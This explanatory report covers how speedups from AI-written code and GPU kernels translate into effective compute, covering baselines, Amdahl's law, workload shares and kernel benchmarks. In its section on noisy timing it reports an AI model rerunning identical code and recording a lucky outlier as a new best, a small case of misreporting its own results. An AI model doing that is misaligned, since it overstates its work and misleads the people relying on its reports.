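# Measuring effective compute gains from AI-assisted software optimisation

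## What a speedup is and what effective compute means

Software optimisation means rewriting a program so that it does the same work in less time on the same hardware. Specialists used to do nearly all of this by hand, but AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands by themselves, now do a growing share. They rewrite the small programs that drive AI chips, the large code projects around them, and the programs that train new AI models. AI development uses so much computing power ("compute") that a faster program can have much the same effect as a larger data centre. Researchers describe this effect as a gain in effective compute. The gain is hard to measure because a program that runs 100 times faster in a test almost never makes a company's whole stock of computers 100 times as useful.

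### One calculation, ten running times

*Software Performance Engineering* (Chen, 2025), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents ten versions of a program that multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. All ten run on one cloud server with 18 processor cores. The textbook method needs about 137 billion additions and multiplications, and the server can in principle carry out 836 billion a second.

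| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over the row above | Share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8x | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1x | 0.014% |
| C with the loops reordered | 178 | 6.5x | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3x | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores at work | 3.04 | 18x | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3x | 13% |
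| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9x | 23% |
| Vector instructions and other tuning by hand | 0.39 | 1.8x | 42% |
| Intel's own library, for comparison | 0.41 | 0.95x | 40% |

Some of these gains come from switching to a faster language, and the largest single gain comes from using all the cores instead of one. Reordering the loops is more instructive because it doesn't change the arithmetic. A processor fetches data from main memory in blocks and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. With the original loop order, 7.7 per cent of requests missed the last level of cache and went to main memory. Reordering the loops reduced this to 1.0 per cent, and the program ran 6.5 times faster. Splitting the matrices into submatrices reduced memory traffic further.

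Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, have the same problem, but worse. Horace He calculates in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022) that Nvidia's A100 can do about fifty ordinary operations in the time it needs to fetch one four-byte number from its main memory. A program that fetches a number, does one thing to it and writes it back therefore leaves the arithmetic units idle nearly all the time. Suppose a program takes the cosine of every number in a list, and then the cosine of every result. Run separately, the two operations each read from memory and write back to it, which makes four trips. A merged ("fused") version reads once, takes both cosines and writes once, in half the time.

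Lowering numerical precision also reduces memory traffic. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four halves the bytes moved, so a program that spends its time on memory traffic can run up to twice as fast. But the rounding is coarser, so the new program no longer gives exactly the same answer as the old one, and somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

A different algorithm can also remove some of the arithmetic. Strassen's 1969 method divides matrices into blocks and multiplies them using seven block multiplications instead of the textbook method's eight, then repeats the saving inside each block. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports that a version of it ran 8 to 30 times faster than NumPy, the standard Python package for numerical work, on large matrices of whole numbers. It had no such advantage on matrices of floating-point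 numbers (roughly, decimals). NumPy uses highly tuned libraries to multiply floating-point matrices but not whole-number ones, so a good part of the gain probably comes from comparing the method with less optimised code.

### Speedup, baseline and utilisation

A speedup is the running time of the old program divided by the running time of the new one, on the same task and the same hardware, so a speedup of 2x means the new program takes half the time. The old program is the baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the figure by orders of magnitude. Chen's best hand-written version is more than 53,000 times faster than the Python program, about 3,000 times faster than plain C, 140 times faster than C with reordered loops and an optimising compiler, and 1.05 times faster than Intel's library. All four figures are correct, but a company that already uses Intel's library would gain only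 5 per cent in speed.

For this reason, the more informative tests use an expert baseline, which is what skilled people achieved on the same task, expressed as their code, their hours or their cost. Intel's library is an expert baseline expressed as code. Anthropic uses hours in the April 2026 system card (a published safety and capability report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It treats a speedup of more than 4x on a language-model training program as equivalent to four to eight hours of expert work.

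Utilisation is the number of useful operations a program carries out per second, as a fraction of the hardware's peak rate. Chen's final version reaches 42 per cent, so the same algorithm could run at most a little over twice as fast on that hardware. This limit doesn't apply to better algorithms. Strassen's method, for example, can finish sooner at lower utilisation because it needs fewer operations. Chen also warns that matrix multiplication is an exception, since most real programs start from a better baseline and have less room for improvement.

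### Kernels, libraries, compilers and the agent's loop

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other accelerator. Training a large model means running kernels over and over. Each one reads its inputs from the chip's main memory and writes its results back. Starting a kernel also takes time, so running many tiny kernels can leave the chip idle. Chip makers and others publish libraries of tuned kernels for common operations. Compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, make some optimisations automatically, including simple fusions. In 2022 Horace He still judged automated systems "no match for human ingenuity" at writing fast kernels, and advised people who wanted more speed to write their own.

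Agents now do that work the way human engineers do, which Chen summarises as "Think, code, run, run, run". An agent reads the program and looks for the part that takes the most time. It edits that part, runs tests to check that the output is still right, times the new version, and keeps the change only if it helped. It may repeat this hundreds of times. The work suits machines unusually well because each result can be measured within seconds or minutes, without a human to judge it.

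Timing measurements are also noisy, so an agent that looks for the lowest one can mistake luck for progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, at the end of an optimisation task, ran about 160 further experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. This inflates the result by only 1.4 per cent, but many real optimisations are no larger.

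Passing the tests is also a weak standard. In *Can AI Optimize Production Code?*, Janapa Reddi and Tschand contrast this generate-and-test routine with deployed software, where engineers also have to review a change, release it in a connected system and watch for problems it causes elsewhere.

### From a faster program to effective compute

The idea of effective compute comes from the study of how AI models improve with scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains it with a graph that has training compute on the horizontal axis and the model's capability on the vertical axis. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The curve rises to the right because more compute produces a better model. A software innovation shifts the curve to the left, so developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI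 calls the size of the shift the compute efficiency gain, and defines effective compute as that gain multiplied by the training compute. If the gain is 3, a laboratory that uses 10^25 operations gets a model as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^25 operations with the old software.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls such a shift a compute multiplier. In his example, a 2x multiplier cuts the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million. He writes that frontier companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and very occasionally one of about 10x.

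The two accounts treat AI-written optimisations differently. Epoch AI's axis counts operations, and a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time, so it does not move the curve. Amodei's axis is money, and the essay explicitly includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. A faster kernel therefore does shift the curve when it is measured in dollars or chip-hours.

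The two sources of gain are utilisation and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability or output obtained per arithmetic operation. OpenAI measured it by how much less compute was needed, as methods improved, to train a network to the level of AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) divides it into effective parameters and effective data, since a better method can have the same effect as using a larger model or training on more text.

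Effective compute in the broad sense includes both how fully software uses the hardware and how many operations it needs. It is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, which is measured relative to a fixed reference date because it has no natural unit. If a laboratory raises its utilisation from 30 to 45 per cent and also finds a training method that needs half the operations, the first change is worth 1.5x and the second 2x, so its effective compute triples. The combined compute multiplier is 3, meaning that the old software would need three times the computing power to match the new. Counting only the reduction in operations would give a multiplier of 2.

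Epoch AI concedes that a clean sideways shift is too simple a picture, because the old and new curves may not be parallel. If they aren't, the gain depends on the scale at which it is measured, so a multiplier is incomplete without that scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design, and reports that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Better training data also moves the curve, and Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

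### Faster programs, cheaper models and busier researchers

People use "AI speedup" to mean three things: a program runs faster, a model of a given ability needs less compute, or a researcher gets more done in a day. Only the first two are compute multipliers. If a laboratory's staff write code four times as quickly, its chips still do the same amount of arithmetic. The staff may then find compute multipliers they would otherwise have missed, but those gains come later and have to be measured separately.

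Different measures of speedup can give very different figures for the same company. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model to estimate the resulting rise in each researcher's output. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and AI sped up nothing else, their output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8x. Research also needs compute for experiments. On one estimate of how the two inputs combine, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, a 2.8x rise in researchers' output speeds up overall research and development by about 1.8x. The 2.8x figure may itself be too high, because AI tends to write longer code for the same function. A plausible correction for that lowers it to around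 2x.

Anthropic surveyed technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview and found an average self-reported productivity gain of about 4x, but it estimated the effect on overall progress at less than 2x. It also estimated that reaching 2x would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that a true 40-fold acceleration of labour would speed up progress by much more than 2x. The disagreement is about how much labour matters relative to compute, which cannot be resolved by timing a kernel.

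Self-reports are weak evidence of speedup. Kwa recounts an experiment with early-2025 tools in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people with AI tools take on extra tasks that are quick to do but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

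### Why forecasters care

Forecasts of AI capability commonly treat software gains as equivalent to extra hardware. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses spending and hardware prices to calculate the physical operations available each year, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective operations. Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast made the same conversion, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). An error in the estimate of algorithmic progress therefore directly affects the predicted dates.

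Kwa estimates that physical compute has been tripling every year, but each increase requires buying and installing more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, think it is unclear whether growth can continue at recent rates to 2030. Software gains don't require new chips. jbetker (2023), in *Compute Multipliers*, a blog post by a machine-learning practitioner, compares a 20 per cent efficiency gain to adding 20 per cent more GPUs to a training fleet. Real extra GPUs would deliver somewhat less, perhaps 18 per cent, because a larger cluster loses time to communication between chips. For a company with 4,000 GPUs at $25,000 each, a 5 per cent gain is worth about $5 million.

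A faster kernel does not help every chip equally. It saves time only in proportion to the share of running time the old kernel took up, and only on hardware that it suits. Janapa Reddi and Tschand point out that a change which speeds up code on one maker's processors can slow it down on another's. Amodei says that companies put the savings entirely into training better models, so their bills don't usually shrink.

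AI-written optimisations are a special case for forecasters because laboratories tend to use the gains to build better AI systems. If AI systems find the compute multipliers, each round of gains could help to produce the next. Epoch AI regards a runaway version of this loop as possible but very uncertain, in part because some software gains appear only when physical compute also grows.

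## How a faster program becomes a compute multiplier

If a program uses one per cent of a company's computing time, rewriting it to run 100 times faster frees just under one per cent of the company's chips. Converting a speedup into a compute multiplier therefore requires knowing the workload share, the fraction of total running time or computing resources that the optimised part used before the change. Benchmarks of AI-written kernels usually don't report this share.

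### Amdahl's law

Take a job that lasts one hour, and let f be the share of that hour that one part takes. If programmers make the part s times faster, it takes f/s of an hour. The rest still takes 1 − f. The new job lasts (1 − f) + f/s hours, so the speedup of the whole is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If one part of a one-hour job takes 40 per cent of the time and becomes twice as fast, the job takes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 hours, a speedup of 1.25x. Even if that part took no time at all, the job would still take 0.6 hours, so improving that part alone cannot raise the speedup above 1.67x. The computer designer Gene Amdahl used this reasoning in 1967 to argue that extra processors do little for a program if much of it can run on only one processor.

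In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured f for seven AI workloads on Nvidia A100 GPUs. They timed every kernel and divided the kernels into those that come from highly tuned libraries and those that an AI-written replacement might plausibly beat. The tuned group includes large matrix multiplications and attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each piece of a text to the others. The first column of figures below gives their measurements, and the other two are calculated from it using Amdahl's law.

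| Workload | Share open to faster kernels | Speedup of the whole if that share runs 2x faster | Speedup of the whole if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 8.9% | 1.05x | 1.10x |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, training | 16.1% | 1.09x | 1.19x |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 16.8% | 1.09x | 1.20x |
| Recommendation model, training | 41.9% | 1.27x | 1.72x |
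| Image-recognition network, in use | 46.1% | 1.30x | 1.86x |
| Image-recognition network, training | 55.3% | 1.38x | 2.24x |
| Recommendation model, in use | 58.2% | 1.41x | 2.39x |

Language models have the least room for speedup, and the larger one has less than the smaller, because tuned matrix multiplications take up more of the running time as models grow. In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote verifiably faster kernels for 22 of 56 standard problems, with a median speedup of 1.235x. If those successes were spread evenly across the running time spent outside the tuned libraries, they would save between 0.7 and 1.3 per cent of a language model's total running time. These limits assume that nobody can beat the tuned libraries, which is too strong an assumption because AI agents have beaten at least one tuned attention library by a wide margin.

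Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts run one after another and do not affect each other. AI chips often compute and exchange data at the same time, so a faster calculation may only mean a longer wait for the data. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *FastKernels* that a kernel 1.5 times faster on one GPU can still slow down a model that runs on several. They had AI agents rewrite large blocks of models, then ran those blocks together with the smaller kernels the same agents had written. For two of the agents, the blocks that still worked lost 12 to 14 per cent of their speedup. The speedup of one block by another agent fell from 30.3x to 7.2x.

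### From one program to a whole stock of chips

A laboratory runs many workloads at once. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be their shares of its chip-hours, and s₁, s₂ and so on the speedups that new software gives them. To produce what it produced before, the laboratory now needs only w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … of its old chip-hours. With all its chips running, it can produce more of everything in the same proportions, and the multiplier is

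1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

The shares must add up to one, so unoptimised work stays in the sum with a speedup of 1. Amdahl's law is the case with two workloads, one of them unchanged. If the chips differ in price, shares of spending are a better measure than shares of chip-hours.

Benchmarks usually report the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n speedups. This is reasonable for comparing agents, because a doubling of speed on one task cancels a halving on another, and one extreme result has less effect than it would on an ordinary average. But it gives every task the same weight, however often anyone runs it. If new software speeds up one of a benchmark's two tasks by 1.05x and the other by 10x, the geometric mean is 3.2x. A company that spends 90 per cent of its chip-hours on the first task and 10 per cent on the second gets a compute multiplier of 1 / (0.9/1.05 + 0.1/10),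 or about 1.15. With the shares reversed, the multiplier would be 5.4.

Weighting the geometric mean by use only partly corrects it. In the 90–10 case, the weighted mean is 1.32x, which is still too high because it multiplies speedups together, while total compute use is a sum of chip-hours.

FastKernels shows how much the weights matter. Oliaro and colleagues tested kernels from five AI agents in 11 complete models and took the geometric mean of the results, weighting each family of models equally so that language models would not dominate. The best average was 1.25x. Much of that came from models such as an image detector, which ran up to 2.2 times faster, while the speed of serving language models changed by no more than 6 per cent. Equal weights are reasonable for a leaderboard, but few companies divide their chip-hours that evenly. A company that spent 98 per cent of its chip-hours serving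 language models and 2 per cent on the image detector would have a multiplier of about 1.07 at best.

### An attention kernel in service

In 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, worked with Nvidia to test a team of AI agents on 235 kernels. In *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, Lin, Modi and colleagues report an average speedup of 1.38x, but this is an unweighted geometric mean, so it can't be converted into a multiplier. For one kernel, however, they also give its share of the workload and a result from a working system, so we can check the arithmetic.

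The kernel computes attention for Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, during "prefill", when the model processes a user's prompt before answering. It ran 1.84 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library optimised by human experts. Attention of this kind takes 2 to 5 per cent of prefill time, depending on the server's setup. When the team put the kernel into SGLang, a program for serving language models, the first word of the answer arrived 3 per cent faster.

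That 3 per cent gain is more than Amdahl's law allows. If attention takes 5 per cent of prefill time, speeding it up by 1.84x makes prefill 2.3 per cent faster, and if it takes 2 per cent, only 0.9 per cent faster. A 3 per cent gain requires saving 2.9 per cent of the old prefill time. With a 5 per cent share, attention would have to run in the remaining 2.1 per cent, a speedup of about 2.4x at the input sizes the server actually handled. With a 2 per cent share, no kernel could produce the gain, because even removing attention entirely would save only 2 per cent.

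There are several possible explanations:

- The 1.84x is itself an average over test cases, and the agents tuned the kernel closely to particular input sizes. The server may have handled mostly sizes on which the kernel did better.
- Attention may have taken more than 5 per cent of the time in this test. A share of 6.4 per cent would be enough, and the share rises with the length of the prompt, because the work of attention grows with the square of the length while most other work grows in proportion to it.
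- The kernel that SGLang was already using may have been slower than the FlashInfer version in the benchmark.
- The time to the first word can include waiting in a queue. On a busy server, each request that finishes sooner also shortens the wait for the requests behind it.
- Rounding and noise could account for part of the gap. A true gain of 2.5 per cent rounds to 3 and needs a speedup of only 1.95x at a 5 per cent share. Cursor gives no margin of error.

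A share near 5 per cent, together with rounding and slightly favourable input sizes, would be enough, so there is little reason to doubt that the kernel helped. But the case shows how much the overall speedup depends on f. In an article on its compiler-tuning tool CompileIQ, Nvidia says attention accounts for about 25 per cent of the arithmetic in language-model inference (running a trained model), and the matrix multiplications around it for about 70 per cent. If attention took 25 per cent of the *time*, the same kernel would give an overall speedup of 13 per cent. The formula uses the share of time, though, which can differ widely from the share of arithmetic.

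The 3 per cent gain applies only to prefill, and the server also has to generate the answer, so it is not yet a compute multiplier either. If prefill took 30 per cent of the server's time, a 3 per cent gain in prefill would speed up serving as a whole by 0.9 per cent. A kernel that is 84 per cent faster would therefore have a compute multiplier of about 1.009.

### Fuller use of the chip, or less work for it

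A chip's hourly output is its peak rate times its utilisation, divided by the number of operations each unit of output needs. Software can raise utilisation or reduce the number of operations per unit.

Utilisation has a ceiling of 100 per cent, so a program that runs at 40 per cent of the peak rate can become at most 2.5 times faster by using the chip more fully. Researchers calculate utilisation in training by multiplying the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed per second by the number of operations each token requires, then dividing by the peak rate (*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, 2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts six operations per token for each parameter in use, and leaves out work that the chip repeats to save memory. A model that uses 10 billion parameters per token therefore needs 60 billion operations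 per token. Nvidia's B300 GPU has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it could process at most 37,500 tokens a second. At the 21 per cent utilisation that the Beam developers reached in their main training run, it would process about 7,900.

Published utilisation figures vary widely, and so does the room for improvement. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on H100 GPUs, which puts the ceiling between 2.3x and 2.6x. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports about 50 per cent for mid-sized models on four H100s, and much less for the smallest and largest models in the same family. Training of *EngGPT2* (2026) averaged about 21 per cent, which puts the ceiling at 4.8x. Utilisation fell well below 10 per cent in the later stages of that training, when the model generates text and learns from it.

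Those later stages could not necessarily run ten times faster, because much of their time goes on moving data, which the peak rate of arithmetic doesn't measure. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from training a model with 14.7 billion parameters. After each batch of text, the program has to read every parameter, read the correction to it and write the new value, which means moving 88 gigabytes of data. At the memory speed the chip can achieve in practice, this should take 59 milliseconds, and they measured 56. The step does very little arithmetic, so its utilisation is close to zero, but a new kernel could only speed it up by moving fewer bytes.

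The ceiling also depends on arithmetic precision. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides by the 16-bit peak even for runs that use 8-bit numbers, to keep its figures comparable. Recent Nvidia chips are roughly twice as fast at 8 bits, so a program running at 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak has a ceiling of about 5x if it can tolerate the coarser rounding.

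Algorithmic efficiency has no such ceiling. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, a gain of about 33x that no improvement in utilisation from 40 per cent could match. (Somebody had to train BERT first, and the 33x leaves out that cost.)

The two gains multiply if both describe the same finished system, but they can overlap when people measure them separately. Suppose one kernel takes 20 per cent of the running time. An engineer makes it twice as fast, which speeds up the whole program by 1.11x. A researcher, working from the original program, finds a method that calls the kernel half as often, also a 1.11x speedup. Multiplying the two gives 1.23x. But with both changes, the kernel takes 5 per cent of the original running time instead of 20, so the true speedup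 is 1.18x.

A method that needs fewer operations may also use the chip less fully. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token, but its chips have to send tokens to one another to reach those parameters. If the operations fall by half while utilisation drops from 40 to 30 per cent, the gain is 1.5x instead of 2x.

Double counting is another danger. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes matrix multiplication software whose reported speed exceeds the hardware's nominal peak. The software performs fewer operations than the textbook method, but the reported rate still counts the textbook number. That is a sensible way to compare speeds, but anyone who recorded the result as higher utilisation and then added a gain for the better algorithm would count the same saving twice.

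### Shifting bottlenecks and changing demand

Each speedup changes the parts' shares of the running time, and so changes how much the next speedup helps. If a part takes half the running time and becomes four times faster, the whole program speeds up by 1.6x and the part's share falls to 20 per cent. Making the same part four times faster again speeds up the program by only 1.18x. An agent that keeps improving the same kernel by the same factor will therefore report equal gains, even though each adds less to the program's speed than the last. Successive speedups of the whole program can be multiplied together, but only if the shares are measured again each time.

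The new bottleneck may lie outside the program. Restarts and the slow warm-up after each one reduced the Beam training run's average utilisation from 21 to 18 per cent. In later training, the model learns from text that other machines generate, so a faster training program soon has to wait for them.

Demand also changes the mix of workloads. If the company with shares of 90 and 10 per cent owns 100 chips, it can produce its old output with about 87 of them after the speedups of 1.05x and 10x. If it uses the other 13 to increase both outputs by the same percentage, its multiplier is 1.15. If it instead puts all 13 into the workload with the 10x speedup, it produces 14 times as much of that output as before. It would have needed 233 chips to match the new total with the old software, so the multiplier is 2.33.

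Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The lower one measures how much more of its original mix of work the company could produce. The higher one values the extra output by the compute it would have needed before the speedup, although the company never chose to produce that much when it needed that much compute. The benefit to the company probably lies between the two. Reports of a multiplier should therefore state the mix of work it applies to, and 1.15 is the safer figure for a company whose needs have not changed.

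### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Two proofs from late 2026 address how efficient algorithms for matrix multiplication can become. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^3 operations with the textbook method and about n^2.81 with Strassen's, and decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. Outside mathematicians have since re-proved this result, including Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) reports that OpenAI published a second proof on 24 November, showing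 that no exact method can have a lower exponent.

An exponent describes how the number of operations grows with matrix size, but it leaves out the constant factor. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the textbook method's n^3 is 512 times as large as n^2.25. A method with the lower exponent would therefore need fewer operations at this size only if its constant were less than 512 times the textbook method's. If its constant were a million times larger, the new method would break even at 100 million rows and columns. A matrix that size, at two bytes per number, would fill 20 million gigabytes.

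*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an algorithm, which OpenAI's October proof does not. Pass packs polynomials together so that most of the unwanted terms cancel, which lets him recover c + 2 products from only c multiplications, and he uses this to build a block rule of Strassen's type. The exponent it can approach is about 2.37 when c is 10 and 2.26 when c is 100, and it tends to 9/4 as c grows. The work of packing and unpacking goes into the constants, which Pass calls "enormous", making this what complexity theorists call a "galactic" algorithm.

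The November proof also shows that any exact method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). The computer-checked version of the proof covers only methods that use no division. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the minimum is 67 million, against 69 billion multiplications for the textbook method. In principle that allows a thousandfold reduction, though nobody knows a method that comes close, and the minimum does not count additions. Neither proof makes any AI system faster today, as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* also points out.

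The measured gains come from much simpler methods. Zhu and colleagues' software uses rules that cut each side of a matrix into two to five pieces. One round of Strassen's rule saves one block multiplication in eight, so it can give at most a 1.14x speedup. Larger rules can do somewhat better. The team timed 960 combinations of matrix sizes from three large AI models, on two kinds of GPU and three kinds of CPU. On average, the software was between 7.5 and 17.9 per cent faster than the best standard library. It adds and subtracts blocks before and after multiplying them, which increases memory traffic. When memory is already the bottleneck, the saving disappears and the software switches back to the standard method.

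Prefill became 11.5 to 18.1 per cent faster inside complete models, while the multiplications timed alone on the same GPUs had gained only 7.5 to 11.8 per cent. As with Cursor's kernel, the whole seems to have gained more than the part. The likely explanation is that the multiplications run faster inside the model than they did alone, because a model's parameters don't change while it is in use and the software can compute their sums in advance.

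## Tests on GPU kernels against libraries and hardware limits

Calculating a compute multiplier requires both a speedup and a workload share. For GPU kernels, the speedup usually comes from a benchmark in which an AI model receives a working program and tries to write a faster replacement. The testers run both programs on random inputs, check that the outputs agree within a tolerance, time each program many times on the same GPU, and average the speedups over a few hundred tasks. Although this procedure varies little, the averages that developers and researchers published in 2026 range from 0.88x to 4.40x. Some of that spread reflects better agents, but much of it comes from the choice of baseline and from how the testers count kernels that are slower than the original.

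### KernelBench and fast_p

The best-known early test dates from February 2025. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard software library for building AI models. One hundred are single operations such as a matrix multiplication, 100 are short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse into one kernel, and 50 are complete models, many of them old ones such as AlexNet. A replacement counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs. The results use a measure called fast_p:

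fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline) / (all tasks)

fast_0 is the share of tasks with a correct kernel at any speed, and fast_1 is the share with a correct kernel that is faster than PyTorch. The measure suited a time when most AI-written kernels were wrong, because a model could not score well with a few very fast kernels among many failures. But fast_1 counts a 1 per cent speedup the same as a 30x speedup, so it doesn't give the size of the speedup, which Amdahl's law requires.

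Early models did badly, matching PyTorch in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the best fast_1 scores on single operations (12 per cent) and sequences of operations (36 per cent), while OpenAI's o1 had the best score on complete models (12 per cent). The models had one attempt at each task and could not run their code. When Ouyang and colleagues gave them error messages and timings over several rounds, the three scores rose to 43, 72 and 18 per cent.

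The results depended on the baseline. PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, which carries out each operation as the program reaches it. It also has a compiler, torch.compile, which fuses operations before running them. DeepSeek-R1's score on single operations rose from 12 per cent against eager mode to 38 per cent against the compiler, although one would expect the compiler to be harder to beat. Compiled programs carry a fixed overhead each time they run, and many of the tasks were so small that this overhead outweighed the time saved by fusing operations. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* later enlarged the inputs, which raised the time for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

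### More attempts and better agent software

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reran KernelBench because METR suspected that the low scores reflected the effort put into the test more than the models' ability. METR removed 45 flawed tasks, such as ones whose output barely depended on the input, and added 14 based on newer models. Its agent ran eight attempts at a time. Whenever one finished, the agent used speed to choose one of the programs written so far and started another attempt from it, up to 300 attempts per task for most models. This cost up to $35 per agent, compared with about $1 in the original test.

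The average speedup, using the best result on each task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, rose from 1.05x to 1.81x. The KernelBench team had used the same models. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 1.81x alone, and the best results across all the models averaged 2.01x. Speeds were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts, so these figures probably understate what early-2025 models could do.

Where every attempt was slower than the original program, METR used the original, as a sensible user would, and recorded a speedup of 1x. Its average therefore can't fall below 1, and can't be compared directly with averages that include slowdowns. The baseline was plain PyTorch code, which METR considers representative of small research groups but not of large companies. METR's agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention 2, an expert-written attention kernel, to new constraints.

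### One setting in PyTorch

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how a weak baseline can inflate a reported speedup. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain tensor cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers much faster than ordinary arithmetic units. PyTorch fully uses them for 32-bit numbers only if the programmer turns on a mode called TF32, which takes one line of code and rounds slightly more coarsely. KernelBench had left TF32 off, so a model could beat PyTorch by writing a kernel that did little more than turn it on.

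Zhang and colleagues switched it on in the baseline and added stricter correctness tests, then evaluated seven models in May 2026. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43x with the old baseline and tests and 0.88x with the new ones. On sequences of operations, the new baseline alone cut its average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the stricter tests lowered it by another 3 per cent. With both changes, no model averaged more than 1x at any level.

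GPT-5.5 still beat the faster baseline on 52 per cent of the single operations, 65 per cent of the sequences and 32 per cent of the complete models. A user would keep those kernels and discard the rest, so with METR's floor the average would be above 1. The test also gave each model five independent tries without letting it run or time anything, whereas agents in normal use can do both. However, 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did, which could outweigh the speedup on a server that is short of memory.

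Averaging speedup over only the correct kernels can also make a system look worse when it solves more tasks. In *KernelBenchX*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five systems on 176 tasks. One system revised its kernels over several rounds, and the share of tasks it got right rose from 18 to 31 per cent while its average speedup fell from 1.58x to 1.44x. Wang and colleagues conclude that revision repairs code without making it faster, but the newly correct kernels lowered the average because they were slower than those that had been correct from the start.

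Their other results are harder to explain away. Of all the correct kernels, 46.6 per cent were slower than eager PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008x. The share of slow kernels ranged from 18 per cent on Nvidia's A100 to 76 per cent on its L20. For a typical kernel, the speedup on the most favourable of six GPUs was 2.15 times the speedup on the least favourable, even though Wang and colleagues timed PyTorch afresh on each. So a speedup needs the name of the GPU next to it as well as the name of the baseline. (In an extreme case of a correct but slow kernel, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, the code passed KernelBench's correctness check while running 300 times slower than PyTorch.)

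### What "hand-written" means

Comparisons with human work have the same problem, since human kernels vary as much as AI ones. Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compared kernels for three operations on four GPUs from different makers. Some kernels were written by hand in Triton (a language for GPU programming), some were generated by PyTorch's compiler or another compiler, Helion, and the rest came from two AI tools, KernelLLM and Makora Generate.

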